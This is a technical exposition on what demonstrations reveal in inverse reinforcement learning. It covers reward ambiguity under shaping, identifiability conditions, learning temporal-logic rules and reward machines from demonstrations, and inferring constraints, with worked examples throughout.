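| Soft-optimal (maximal causal entropy) | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |

Two rewards rank all policies the same way by average discounted reward exactly when they differ only by shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. Shaping changes this average by the same amount for every policy, and redistribution doesn't change it. Every reward that fits a noisy demonstrator's policy therefore ranks all policies correctly, including those the demonstrator would rarely follow.

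An optimal demonstrator usually reveals only which options are best, not how the rest are ranked. Suppose somebody chooses a drink every morning, and tea is worth 3, coffee 2 and water 0. An optimal drinker has tea every day, and would do the same if coffee were worth 0 and water 2. A soft-optimal drinker with λ = 1 has tea on 70.5 per cent of mornings, coffee on 26 per cent and water on 3.5 per cent. Coffee is chosen e² times as often as water, which shows that it is worth 2 more. According to Skalse and Abate, every environment has rewards that share their optimal actions but rank policies differently, except one with a single state and two actions. In a few cases the optimal actions determine the whole ranking, for instance when tea and coffee tie for best and only water is left.

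The result for noisy demonstrators assumes that the observer knows the probabilities exactly, and this matters most when mistakes are rare. At λ = 0.1, the drinker has coffee about once in 22,000 mornings and water about once in ten trillion. In practice, an observer learns no more from this drinker than from an optimal one.

Skalse and Abate also show how to check whether two inferred rewards differ only by shaping and redistribution. They take any policy, such as a coin toss, and compute its ordinary value V under each reward. They then replace each reward by its average for that state and action, minus V(s), plus the discounted average of V at the next state. The two rewards differ only by shaping and redistribution exactly when the resulting tables are identical. For both the flat and the lopsided reward, every entry is zero.

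The ranking is enough to choose a policy in the same environment. An observer who needs the reward itself has to collect evidence from other environments or make more assumptions about the reward.

### Assuming that one reward is known

The usual assumption in econometrics is that the observer already knows the reward for one action in each state, called the anchor action. If that reward is zero, the formula of Cao and colleagues gives an equation for v:

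$$v(s) = \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a_s)\,v(s') - \lambda \log \pi(a_s \mid s)$$

Here a_s is the anchor action in state s. There is one equation and one unknown for each state, and Kang shows that the solution is unique. The rewards for the other actions then follow from the same formula. In the two rooms, with staying as the anchor, the equation is v = 0.9v + 0.69 in each room. Both rooms are therefore worth 6.93, and the reward for moving is zero.

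If the demonstrator actually had the lopsided reward, this answer would be wrong by more than 9 for each move. The behaviour could not reveal the error, because every soft-optimal policy has exactly one fitting reward with the anchor at zero. Kang calls setting the anchor to zero a normalisation because it picks one reward from the feasible set without excluding any behaviour. The recovered rewards are the demonstrator's own only if the anchor's stated payoff is correct, which is more plausible for some actions than others. In Rust's study of when to replace a bus engine, the anchor is replacement, and Kang treats the price of a new engine as part of the model.

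### Assuming that only the state matters

A reward that depends only on the state has n unknowns instead of nk, which gives the observer a chance of finding them all. When every move succeeds, comparing two actions a and b in the same state gives

$$v(s_a) - v(s_b) = \frac{\lambda}{\gamma} \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)}$$

where s_a and s_b are the states they lead to. The immediate reward is the same for both actions, so any preference between them must come from where they lead. The coin-tossing demonstrator shows no preference, so the two rooms must have equal values and equal rewards. This leaves the flat reward, up to a constant, and rules out the lopsided one. If the demonstrator instead headed for the right room 90 per cent of the time from either room, the right room's reward would have to be 2.44 higher than the left's.

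Behaviour can contradict the assumption that the reward depends only on the state. From either room, the demonstrator chooses whether to spend the next step on the left or the right. If only the rooms matter, the probability of each choice should be the same from both. A demonstrator who goes right 90 per cent of the time from the left room but only half the time from the right room therefore cannot have a state-only reward. In general, according to Cao and colleagues, a state-only reward exists if and only if a single function v satisfies all the comparisons at once. Even when one exists, the true reward may depend on actions, because the same policy also fits many rewards that do.

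The comparisons identify the reward only if they connect all the states. Two states are linked if the demonstrator can reach either one in a single step from the same state. Cao and colleagues prove that, when every move succeeds, a state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when chains of links join every state to every other. The two rooms meet this condition because the demonstrator can reach both from the left room. If staying were impossible and each room had two doors, both leading to the other room, the demonstrator would never choose between the rooms, so no link would join them. We could then add 1 to the reward of the left room and subtract 1/0.9 from that of the right without affecting any choice.

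Uncertain outcomes make the condition harder to meet, because each action then leads to a mixture of states and the demonstrator compares only averages. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme example in which every action leads to a state drawn uniformly at random. Even if one state is worth 10 more than the rest, no action makes it more likely, so the soft-optimal policy chooses every action with equal probability, with or without the bonus. According to Kang, a state-only reward is identifiable in an uncertain environment only if constant functions are the only functions whose average value at the next state is the same under every action. It is not enough for different actions to lead to different mixtures. Cao and colleagues show that the linking test still works if each state has as many actions with linearly independent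 transition probabilities as it has possible next states.

In 2018 Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine built the state-only assumption into a learning algorithm called adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. It trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's transitions from a learner's, and scores each transition by g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s). Ideally, g becomes the reward and h absorbs any shaping. Kang shows that after perfect training the score equals log π(a|s), which the observer could have obtained directly from the policy. Separating g from h requires four conditions: the true reward depends only on the state, every move succeeds, links join all the states, and training has reached its exact optimum. The algorithm can scale to problems where nobody could tabulate the policy, but the reward is identifiable because of these conditions, not because of the training method.

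### Assuming that a few features matter

If a reward is a weighted sum of known features, the only unknowns are the weights, one per feature. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour derive a matrix that shows which combinations of weights can be learned from a soft-optimal demonstrator's behaviour. The calculation starts with how much each action would raise each feature's expected future total above the policy's average in that state. Each entry in the matrix is the product of these numbers for two features, averaged over the trajectories. If the matrix sends a combination of weights to zero, that combination never makes one action better than another, so it can't be detected from any demonstrations.

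These combinations do not depend on the true weights, so the observer can run the test before recording any demonstrations. The observer only needs to set every weight to zero, which makes the demonstrator choose at random, and compute the matrix for that policy. Suppose one feature indicates being in the left room and another indicates being in the right. The test finds a single undetectable combination, the sum of the two features. The demonstrator is always in one room or the other, so raising both weights equally does not change its behaviour.

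### Using a known end to the task

The lopsided reward produces the same behaviour as the flat one partly because the demonstrator's task never ends. Suppose instead that the task ends after a fixed number of steps, the demonstrator knows this, and nothing afterwards has any value. Only the immediate reward then matters on the last step. At that step, a demonstrator in the left room with the lopsided reward, which gives 9.31 for moving, moves 99.99 per cent of the time, while one with the flat reward still moves half the time.

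Potential shaping no longer leaves the behaviour unchanged here, because its terms don't cancel completely. After T steps they leave γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), and the first term depends on where the demonstrator ends up. The demonstrator's choices at the last step show how the rewards of different actions compare within each room. Choices at the step before also depend on which room the demonstrator will end up in, so they show how the rooms compare. By a result of Cao and colleagues, two steps are enough to identify the reward up to a constant in the two-room example.

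Kim and colleagues work out when this succeeds, assuming that every move succeeds, the reward function does not change over time, and the demonstrator is soft-optimal. Without discounting and with λ = 1, the probability of a trajectory is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The policy therefore determines the total rewards of all trajectories from a given start, up to a shared constant. They call a problem *weakly identifiable* when the observer can recover these totals, and *strongly identifiable* when the observer can also recover the reward for each state and action, up to a constant. Recovering these individual rewards from the totals requires solving a system of linear equations. Each trajectory gives one equation, whose coefficients count how often the trajectory includes each state and action. The system has a unique solution, up to the constant, only if the trajectories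 are varied enough.

The test for this uses a graph with a point for every pair of a state and an action, and an arrow from one pair to another if the second can follow the first. Kim and colleagues prove that, when every point can be reached from every other by following arrows, the reward is strongly identifiable for a long enough task if and only if no whole number greater than 1 divides the length of every cycle. This is because the demonstrator can then reach every point in exactly the same number of steps, by going round cycles of different lengths before heading for its destination. If t steps are enough to reach every point from some starting point, a task of 2t steps is long enough to identify the reward.

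An action that keeps the demonstrator in place creates a cycle of length 1, so the two-room example passes immediately. The version with two doors and no way to stay put fails because every cycle has an even length. Every trajectory from the left room alternates between the rooms in the same order, so the observer can again shift reward from one room to the other. An existing algorithm finds the greatest common divisor of the cycle lengths in time proportional to the number of arrows. If some points cannot reach others, Kim and colleagues offer a slower test that checks directly whether all points can be reached in the same number of steps. Passing this test is sufficient for strong identifiability, but failing it does not rule strong identifiability out.

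Kim and colleagues suggest that a neuroscientist who wants to infer a mouse's preferences should build a maze in which the mouse can stay still. This advice depends heavily on the task ending at a known time. Both rooms in the coin-toss example allow staying still, but the flat and lopsided rewards are indistinguishable when the task never ends. If the mouse has the same chance of being lifted out at every step, the task counts as endless, because a constant chance of stopping has the same effect as discounting. The reward must also stay the same from step to step. Cao and colleagues show that if it can change, the observer can choose a separate v for every step before the end, and the whole ambiguity returns.

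### States the demonstrator never reaches

So far the observer has known the whole policy, but trajectories may not show all of it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that observed trajectories determine a soft-optimal policy in every state the demonstrator visits, and that the set of states it can visit does not depend on the reward. The policy therefore stays unknown only in states that no sequence of actions can reach from the start, such as those inside a locked room.

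The observer has no action probabilities to put into the formula for states the demonstrator never visits. All k rewards in such a state are therefore free, compared with one free number in a visited state. These free rewards don't affect the inferred reward in visited states, because no observed choice could have led to the unvisited ones. But a robot that starts in the locked room and follows the inferred reward would act on numbers that came entirely from the observer's assumptions or an algorithm's default settings.

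Missing coverage also weakens the state-only assumption. Kang shows that if the links between states fall into separate groups, each group has its own unknown constant, even when the demonstrator visits all of them. A state that no action leads to, such as a starting point the demonstrator never returns to, is not part of any comparison, so the observer can raise its value and reward together by any amount.

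An optimal demonstrator leaves more states unvisited, including many it could easily have reached. Ng and Russell's list then lacks the inequalities for those states. The inequalities along the observed route still require the alternatives to be no better than the demonstrator's choices, but they allow any rewards in the unvisited states low enough to keep the demonstrator away.

### Rewards behind a language model

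The same algebra applies to a language model that developers have tuned from a reference model, by maximising a reward minus λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model's responses. Treat the prompt as the state and the whole response as a single action, so that there is no future and γ is 0. The penalty has the same effect as adding λ log π_ref(y|x) to the reward of a soft-optimal demonstrator, where π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the reference model gives response y to prompt x. The theorem of Cao and colleagues then gives

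$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + v(x)$$

Anyone who knows λ and can compute both models' probabilities can therefore recover the reward except for v(x), a term that depends only on the prompt. If tuning made one response to a prompt four times as likely and another twice as likely, the first had a reward λ log 2 (about 0.69λ) higher than the second. But even unlimited responses would not show whether a good answer to a medical question had a higher reward than a good answer to a riddle, because the model never chooses between prompts. The formula also assumes that tuning reached the optimum. If the developers stopped earlier, the formula gives a reward for which the tuned model would be optimal, which may not be the reward they used.

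## Inferring rules about the order of events

Some tasks depend on what the agent did earlier. On the grid with water and lava, the full rule is to reach a recharging tile, never touch lava and, after touching water, dry off before recharging. Recharging completes the task for a dry robot but violates the rule for a wet one, even if both are beside the same recharging tile with the same moves available. A reward that depends only on the current tile and move is the same for both robots.

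The state lacks the memory that the drying rule requires. In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017) count two bits: whether the robot is wet, and whether it has ever recharged while wet. As with the courier who had to collect the post first, an ordinary reward works only if someone already knows which bits to add to the state. Adding the whole history would cover every case, but with four moves available at each step, there are over a billion sequences of 15 moves.

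An *automaton* stores only the part of the history that matters. It has a small number of nodes, and each event moves it from one node to another. If a trip ends at the first recharge, the following automaton describes the task:

| Current node | Water | Drying tile | Recharging tile | Lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry (start) | Wet | Dry | Done | Failed |
| Wet | Wet | Dry | Failed | Failed |

A trajectory counts as doing the task if it leads to "Done". Temporal logic expresses such rules as formulas. The drying rule is

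$$H\big((\text{recharge} \wedge P\,\text{water}) \rightarrow (\neg\text{water}\; S\; \text{drying})\big)$$

Here H means "at every step so far", P means "at least once so far", and a S b means that a has held ever since b last held. The formula means that whenever the robot recharges after having touched water, it has not touched water since its last visit to a drying tile. Other temporal logics describe future steps, with operators for "always", "eventually" and "until".

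### Combining rules and moving them elsewhere

Joining two rules with "and" gives a rule that accepts exactly the trajectories that satisfy both. An observer can therefore learn separately that an agent must recharge without touching lava and that it must dry off first. Adding two rewards does not guarantee behavior that satisfies both goals. If recharging earns 10 and touching lava incurs a penalty of 3, an impatient agent may cross the lava to recharge sooner, depending on the sizes of the rewards and the discount factor.

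A rule also keeps its meaning when the environment changes. In the 2017 paper, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning to fit a reward to demonstrations of recharging while avoiding lava. With a discount factor of 0.69, an agent maximising this reward avoided the lava and recharged. When they removed one recharging tile, the agent maximising the same reward went through the lava. The rule "recharge and never touch lava" would still have excluded that path.

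*Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (2026) gives an example of a learned rule that did transfer. A robot had to visit a shipwreck and a school of fish in either order, preferably the wreck first, and avoid coral reefs. From 1,000 traces, the program recovered an automaton with the correct structure and probabilities within 0.02 of the true ones. When the fish moved into the robot's path to the wreck, a planner using the same automaton visited the fish first, which the task allowed. However, the traces came from the true automaton, which produces both orders. A demonstrator who always took the best route might have shown only one order, leaving the observer unable to know that the other was acceptable.

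Yes-or-no rules cannot express every objective. For example, "run as fast as possible" does not divide runs into acceptable and unacceptable ones. However, the 2017 paper points out that the rule "win the race" has much the same effect if every extra step brings a risk of losing.

### Learning from successes alone

A task specification, like a language in the mathematical sense, is a set of sequences, so inferring a task from successful demonstrations resembles inferring a language from its strings, which E. Mark Gold studied in 1967. Gold's learner sees the strings of an unknown language one at a time, in any order, with every string appearing at least once, and guesses the language after each one. It identifies the language *in the limit* if, after finitely many guesses, it reaches the right answer and never changes it. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025)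 stresses that the learner never sees a string from outside the language and is never told whether a guess was correct.

Gold proved that no learner can always settle on the correct language from positive examples alone if the candidates include every finite language and at least one infinite one. The same argument applies to a guard who may walk at most one lap of a building, at most two, at most any other number, or as many as the guard likes. A learner shown only one-lap patrols must eventually guess "at most one", because if that is the true rule, it will never see anything else. After that guess, it sees two-lap patrols as well until it guesses "at most two", and so on. The learner never settles on a rule, although the patrols together include every length that "any number of laps" permits. A learner that guesses "any number" from the start and never changes its guess fails whenever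 there is a limit, because no permitted patrol contradicts the guess.

Negative examples remove this difficulty. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) describes the strategy of guessing the infinite language until a negative example rules it out and leaves only finite languages.

Gold's theorem applies to automata. The languages they recognise, called regular languages, include all the finite ones and many infinite ones, so nobody can identify them in general from successes alone. In 1980 Dana Angluin found the exact condition for identifying a class of languages this way, which *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) restates. Each language needs a "tell-tale", a finite set of its strings that no strictly smaller language in the class contains. "Any number of laps" has no tell-tale, because any finite collection of patrols also fits a rule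 that limits the number of laps. If the observer caps the number of nodes in the automaton, only finitely many languages remain, and each has a tell-tale.

A cap alone does not solve the problem for demonstrations, because Gold's model assumes that every valid string eventually appears, and a demonstrator who always takes the best route shows only a few of the valid trajectories. Another remedy is to also give the learner the steps the machine takes to accept each string. According to *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026), Peng and colleagues restored identifiability for the standard classes of formal languages this way. For the drying rule, this would be like seeing "wet" or "dry" after every move.

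### Shortcuts the demonstrator did not take

Demonstrations carry information that Gold's strings lack, because the demonstrator is trying to achieve a goal. A robot that makes a long detour to dry off probably does so because the shorter route would have failed. The observer can therefore treat the shorter route as a negative example, even though nobody has demonstrated or labelled a failure. This is useful in robotics, where demonstrating a failure, such as crashing into an obstacle, may be unsafe.

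Chou, Ozay and Berenson built an algorithm on this idea in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2020). They assume that the demonstrator minimises a cost, such as path length, while satisfying an unknown formula, and that each demonstration's cost is at most 1 + δ times the lowest cost of any valid path. If another path between the same endpoints obeys the constraints the observer already knows, but its cost is less than the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ, it must violate the formula. The algorithm proposes a short formula that the demonstrations satisfy, then looks for a path that also satisfies it but has a cost below this threshold. If it finds one, it marks that path as invalid and proposes another formula. Given a planner that always finds such a path when one exists, the algorithm returns a shortest formula that explains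 the demonstrations, if the grammar contains one.

Paths that score worse than the demonstration on the demonstrator's objective are not labeled as negative examples, because the demonstrator would have avoided them anyway. The demonstration therefore gives no evidence of a rule if the best path without that rule already obeys it.

Chou and colleagues show this with a task that requires visiting one region before another. Their first demonstration visits the regions in the required order, but it is also the shortest path that visits both in any order, so it fits a formula that requires the order and one that doesn't equally well. In a second demonstration, the required order makes the path longer, which distinguishes the two formulas.

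Suppose a courier in an 8-metre corridor must collect a key 3 metres from the west end, then open a locker 5 metres from the west end, and leave at the end opposite the start. Walking past the locker does not count as opening it. Starting in the west, the courier reaches the key first and walks 8 metres, with or without the ordering rule. Starting in the east, the courier walks 12 metres: 5 to the key, 2 back to the locker and 5 to the exit. Opening the locker first would have taken only 8 metres, so the observer can infer that this order fails.

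That inference depends on how careful the observer thinks the courier is. If δ is 0.5 or more, a 12-metre walk could be a poor solution to a task with an 8-metre optimum, and the shortcut no longer counts as a negative example. An observer who allows for sloppier demonstrators is less likely to infer rules that don't exist, but more likely to miss real rules that add little distance to the walk.

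In another test by Chou and colleagues, a simulated robot had to visit a mug, a coffee machine and a goal, in that order, while avoiding obstacles. From a demonstration on one floor plan, the algorithm learned that the mug came before the coffee machine, but not that the coffee machine came before the goal. On a second floor plan, the demonstrator doubled back to the coffee machine before going to the goal. Given both demonstrations, the algorithm's first candidate rule was to visit all three places in any order. It found a more efficient path that satisfied this rule, and then recovered the full rule.

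They also taught a simulated seven-joint robot arm to press a tap's button, grasp a cup and deliver it to a customer, using two human demonstrations recorded in virtual reality. In the second round, the candidate formula still allowed the arm to grasp the cup before pressing the button. Grasping the cup first allowed a path that was better than one of the demonstrations under the task's objective, which ruled the candidate out. The other demonstration was already optimal for the wrong formula, so it did not help at this step. The algorithm also ignored an irrelevant region that both demonstrations passed through, because passing through it did not make the path any worse. For the same reason, it could have missed a required region that lay on the way.

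### Local and global optimality

Which formulas the observer can exclude depends on how much the demonstrator planned. Suppose the courier chose a sequence of stops for no particular reason and then walked the shortest path through them. This path is *locally optimal*, because small changes would not shorten it, but a different sequence might have been much shorter. The path therefore reveals nothing about why the courier chose that sequence. A path is *globally optimal* if no other valid sequence would have allowed a shorter one. Chou and colleagues also define an intermediate condition, *spec-optimality*, under which the demonstrator does not lengthen the path to visit or avoid a region unless the formula requires it.

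| Assumed demonstrator | Formulas excluded | Formulas that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and locally optimal | Those the path violates | "Anything goes" |
| Spec-optimal | Those that make a costly visit unnecessary, such as "visit either region" | "Visit both in any order" |
| Globally optimal | Those that a cheaper path would satisfy | Those whose best paths cost the same |

They prove that each stronger assumption leaves a subset of the formulas left by the previous one. For the 12-metre walk, an observer who assumes spec-optimality can infer that the key and the locker both matter, but must assume global optimality to infer that their order matters. Stronger assumptions are also easier to violate. If the courier went to the key first out of habit, an observer who assumed global optimality would infer an ordering rule that does not exist.

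### Weighing a rule by its likelihood

Probabilistic methods replace the sharp cost limit with a likelihood, so one odd detour counts as evidence but is not conclusive. The model in the 2017 paper by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues needs only two numbers for each rule: how often the demonstrator satisfies it, and how often an agent choosing random actions would. If all ten demonstrations satisfy a rule that a random agent satisfies half the time, they are 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as likely under that rule as under random behaviour. For a rule that a random agent satisfies one time in ten, the factor is ten billion. For the rule "anything goes", the factor is one, because random behaviour always satisfies it.

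This corrects the bias towards permissive rules, but on its own it favours rules that are too strict. The strictest rule that fits is "follow exactly one of these ten paths", and no other rule makes the demonstrations more likely. The observer must therefore restrict the candidate rules or penalise complicated ones.

The 2017 model also allows the predicted actions to depend on chance events that have not happened yet, which is unrealistic on a windy grid. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia corrected this by using causal entropy, under which each action depends only on the past. Their model can infer a task even from a failed demonstration, because the moves the agent attempted are still evidence for some goals over others when the wind makes it fail.

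### Searching for an automaton

Computing a rule's likelihood does not help much if the observer has to check every possible automaton. Demonstration Informed Specification Search, the method that Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested on the windy grid, uses the demonstrations to decide which automaton to try next. It looks for the automaton φ with the lowest score

$$U(\varphi) = \text{size}(\varphi) + \theta\, h(\varphi), \qquad h(\varphi) = -\sum_i \ln P(\xi_i \mid \varphi)$$

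The size is the number of bits needed to write down the automaton's nodes, which of them count as success, and the transitions between different nodes. The second term, h, is the *surprise*, which is large when a soft-optimal agent with task φ would be unlikely to produce the demonstrations. The weight θ was 1 in the experiments. Under this score, a task's probability is proportional to e^(−U), so an extra bit is worth adding only if it makes the demonstrations at least 2.7 times as likely.

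The search repeats four steps:

1. **Propose an automaton.** A solver lists the 20 smallest automata that agree with all the paths labelled so far, and the program picks one at random, favouring small ones. At first there are no labels.
2. **Locate the surprise.** The program computes how an agent with this task would behave. For each point along a demonstration, it calculates how the surprise would change if leaving the demonstrated path there became more valuable.
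3. **Relabel a path.** The program picks an influential point and generates a path that leaves the demonstration there. If leaving looks too attractive, it takes a path that the automaton accepts and labels it a failure. If leaving does not look attractive enough, it takes a path that the automaton rejects and labels it a success.
4. **Search again.** The program proposes an automaton that agrees with the new label. It keeps a proposal that lowers the score and occasionally one that raises it, to avoid getting stuck. Every ten rounds it returns to one of the best candidates so far.

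For example, suppose the program has proposed the rule "recharge and avoid lava". Under this rule, the wet agent's detour to the drying tile is surprising, because the agent could have gone straight to a recharging tile. The program therefore labels the direct path a failure and searches for a small automaton that rejects it but accepts the demonstrated path. One of the simplest such automata includes the drying rule.

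The direct path serves the same purpose as the lower-cost paths of Chou and colleagues. The labels on those paths follow from an assumed limit on the demonstrator's cost, whereas the direct path's label is a guess that this program can reverse in a later round. The program also needs no success labels for the demonstrations.

### What the grid experiment recovered

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues ran two tests on the windy grid. In the first, they gave the program two complete demonstrations, one direct and one in which the agent slipped into the water, and it had to infer the whole task. In the second, they gave it only the start of the trip through the water, but specified in advance that the task included recharging and avoiding lava.

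The program recovered the drying rule in both tests. In the first, the score fell sharply at round 15, when the program found that one kind of tile led to a node the automaton could never leave. In the second, the program found a probable automaton in fewer than six rounds. In both tests, it found better-scoring automata in fewer rounds than two alternatives, one that tried automata in order of size and one that chose the points for relabelling at random.

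Its mistakes mainly concerned what should happen after the tile that was effectively a dead end. An agent there could do little to change the outcome within the 15 steps it planned ahead, so different rules for what came next left the surprise unchanged. Redirecting a transition from one node to another need not change the description length either. With both terms equal, searching longer could not have distinguished between the rival automata.

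The success also depended on a lucky demonstration in which the wind blew the agent into the water on its first move, which happens on one trip in 32. The researchers also helped the search by removing blank tiles from the labelled paths and merging repeated visits to the same kind of tile. This favours automata that do not count steps, so a rule such as "stay on the drying tile for three steps" would have been much harder to find.

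### Reward machines

A *reward machine* combines the two kinds of objective. It is an automaton that gives a reward at each transition, so it can express both the order of events and how much each one matters. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) shows what a soft-optimal demonstrator's behaviour reveals about a reward machine. The observer knows how likely each action is in each state after each history of events, but can't see the rewards or the machine's current node.

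If two histories lead to the same state but the demonstrator then acts differently, the machine must be in a different node after each history. Shehab and colleagues call such a pair a negative example, although neither history need be a failure. They use a solver to search for the smallest machine that puts the two histories in every such pair in different nodes, and they infer the rewards with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

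The observer does not need arbitrarily long histories. If the environment has |S| states and the machine has at most u nodes, histories of length |S|u² are enough to find a machine that predicts the same behaviour as the true one. This is because, when the true machine and a candidate run side by side, there are at most |S|u² combinations of a state and two nodes. Any longer history repeats a combination, and cutting out the loop between the repeats gives a shorter history that ends in the same combination. For a robot patrolling four rooms on a 16-tile grid, with a four-node machine, the bound is 256 steps, but histories of six steps left only six candidates, all of them the true machine with its nodes renamed.

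This guarantee covers behaviour, but more than one machine may fit the same behaviour. In another test, a robot had to stack blocks in one arrangement and then a second without passing through a forbidden one. Success earned a reward of 1 at every later step, while passing through the forbidden arrangement earned 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. In both cases the robot's later actions no longer affected its reward, so it moved at random, and the observer had no reason to place success and failure in separate nodes. The true machine had four nodes, but more than 1,000 machines with up to four nodes fitted the behaviour. Only one three-node machine did, apart from renaming the nodes, so choosing the smallest machine gave a unique answer with the wrong memory structure.

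In a follow-up, *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) no longer told the program which tiles counted as which events. The same length bound still holds. On a 16-tile warehouse grid, histories of up to three steps left more than 150,000 candidates, while histories of up to nine steps left 12, all renamings of the true one. Both guarantees assume that the observer knows the exact action probabilities after each history, which a finite set of demonstrations can only approximate.

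Some features of a reward machine never affect optimal behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) proves that two machines with random rewards have the same optimal policy if their expected rewards are the same. An observer of that policy therefore can't learn how much the rewards vary.

Visiting every node is not enough to identify a machine either. Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, prove a similar result for environments with memory. In their example, a freight planner avoids a route for one period after every late delivery, so the planner's records can never show whether delays persist into that period. Their algorithm checks whether two models can be distinguished by running both automata side by side and looking for a reachable pair of nodes where the predictions differ. Its running time grows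 in proportion to the number of such pairs, and it agreed with an exhaustive check on all 3,700 pairs of models they tried. An observer can compare two soft-optimal tasks in a similar way, by looking for a reachable state and pair of nodes where the policies differ.

When somebody can label trajectories as acceptable or not, the observer no longer has to infer the negative examples. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, let a program choose the trajectories for a simulated teacher to label. When the program compared every candidate formula, of which there were as many as 5.1 million, it identified all 36 targets. After ten initial labels, it needed an average of 6.2 more if any sequence of events was possible, and 2.5 more if the sequences had to be feasible in a particular environment. In the second case, the program treats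 two formulas as the same if they disagree only about sequences that are impossible in that environment, so the formula it returns may stop matching the teacher's intention when the environment changes.

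## Inferring what the demonstrator avoids

A demonstrator may never appear in a place because they are obeying a ban, have no use for the place or can't reach it. Suppose the campus courier never appears in the rose garden, in the library or on ice. A path through the rose garden would save a minute on every trip, yet the courier rides round it. The library is open but isn't on the way to anything. There is no ice because all the recordings are from July. Only the rose garden gives the observer real evidence of a ban, because it is the only one of the three that the courier loses time by avoiding.

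In Scobee and Sastry's formula, the weight of each case depends on how likely an unrestricted courier is to break the ban. This probability is high for the rose garden and zero for the ice. For the library, it is zero if the courier is optimal. If the courier sometimes wanders, it is slightly above zero, so a long record can provide some evidence, as it did for lava on the long route.

A learning program can easily mistake a place nobody needed to visit for a forbidden one. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) simulated two travellers on a 6-by-6 grid, one that preferred grass and one that preferred rocks. Neither could enter water. From ten trips by each traveller, the program correctly inferred that water was forbidden, but it also banned several harmless tiles that neither had visited, including one near the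 top right corner. Like Scobee and Sastry's algorithm, the program adds a ban when doing so makes the demonstrations sufficiently more likely. If the travellers' preferences are held fixed, banning an unvisited tile can never make the demonstrations less likely, so only the threshold for adding a ban protects against falsely banning such a tile.

### Constraints that leave no trace

For constraints on continuous quantities, calculus shows exactly when a ban affects behaviour. Suppose an angler wades out from a bank towards fish 5 metres away. Standing x metres out has a cost of f(x) = (x − 5)², and a rule forbids going further than b metres, so c(x) = x − b must not be positive. At the angler's best permitted position, there is a number λ, called the multiplier, that satisfies

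$$f'(x) + \lambda\, c'(x) = 0, \qquad c(x) \le 0, \qquad \lambda \ge 0, \qquad \lambda\, c(x) = 0$$

These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, or KKT conditions for short. (In this section λ is a multiplier, not the temperature of a soft-optimal demonstrator.)

If the limit is 3 metres, the angler stands at 3 metres. The slope of the cost there is −4, so the multiplier is 4, which means that moving the limit out by a centimetre would lower the angler's cost by about 0.04. An observer who knows where the fish are can infer the limit exactly from seeing the angler stop 2 metres short of them.

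If the limit is 7 metres, the angler stands at 5 metres, where c(x) is −2. The multiplier must then be zero to satisfy the last condition, so the first condition becomes f′(x) = 0, the same as for an angler with no limit. A constraint like this is *inactive*. Every limit of 5 metres or more leads to the same position, so the observer can conclude only that the limit, if there is one, is at least 5 metres.

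*Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) applies the conditions to whole trajectories, with a separate multiplier for each time step. A constraint contributes to the equations only at the steps where the demonstrator is at the constraint's boundary.

The KKT conditions compare a trajectory only with slight variations of itself. For example, the demonstrator took a 6-step detour because lava lay on the 4-step route. If the two routes are far apart, the detour never touches the lava, so all the multipliers are zero and the conditions hold just as they would without a ban. The evidence for the ban comes from comparing the detour with the 4-step route, which is not a slight variation of it.

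### Cheaper paths that the demonstrator declined

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) based an algorithm on this comparison in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, two years before they used the same idea to learn temporal-logic formulas. The observer knows the demonstrator's cost function, how the system moves, and where each path must start and end. The unknown is a set of forbidden states, which is the same for every task. Any path that scores lower on the cost function than an optimal demonstration must enter this set or break a known constraint.

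If a path is better than the demonstrated one by the task's objective, at least one of its states must be forbidden, but the comparison doesn't show which. Suppose the path has ten states and only the start and the goal are known to be safe. The other eight can be permitted or forbidden in 256 combinations, and the path rules out only the one in which all eight are permitted. If seven of the eight are already known to be safe, the remaining one must be forbidden, which rules out half of the remaining combinations. The algorithm therefore looks for better paths that differ from the demonstration in only a short stretch.

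It then assigns each cell of a grid a 0 for safe or a 1 for unsafe. Every cell that a demonstration passes through must be 0, and every lower-cost path must contain at least one 1. To check whether a cell must be unsafe, the program sets it to 0 and looks for an assignment that still meets these requirements. If none exists, the cell is unsafe in every assignment that meets them.

Chou and colleagues illustrate the method on a 5-by-5 grid with a U-shaped unsafe region. The demonstrator can move in eight directions and takes the shortest safe path. Each of the 25 cells could be safe or unsafe, so there are initially 2²⁵ (about 33.6 million) possible unsafe sets.

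| Demonstrations | Sets that fit the safe paths | Sets that also fit the inferred unsafe paths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The middle column comes from counting the cells that the demonstrator has visited. The first path clears seven cells, leaving 2¹⁸ possibilities. Four paths clear 17 cells and leave eight, which gives 2⁸, or 256. All eight are forbidden, so no safe path can clear another one, and without the inferred unsafe paths the count would stay at 256 however many demonstrations the observer collected.

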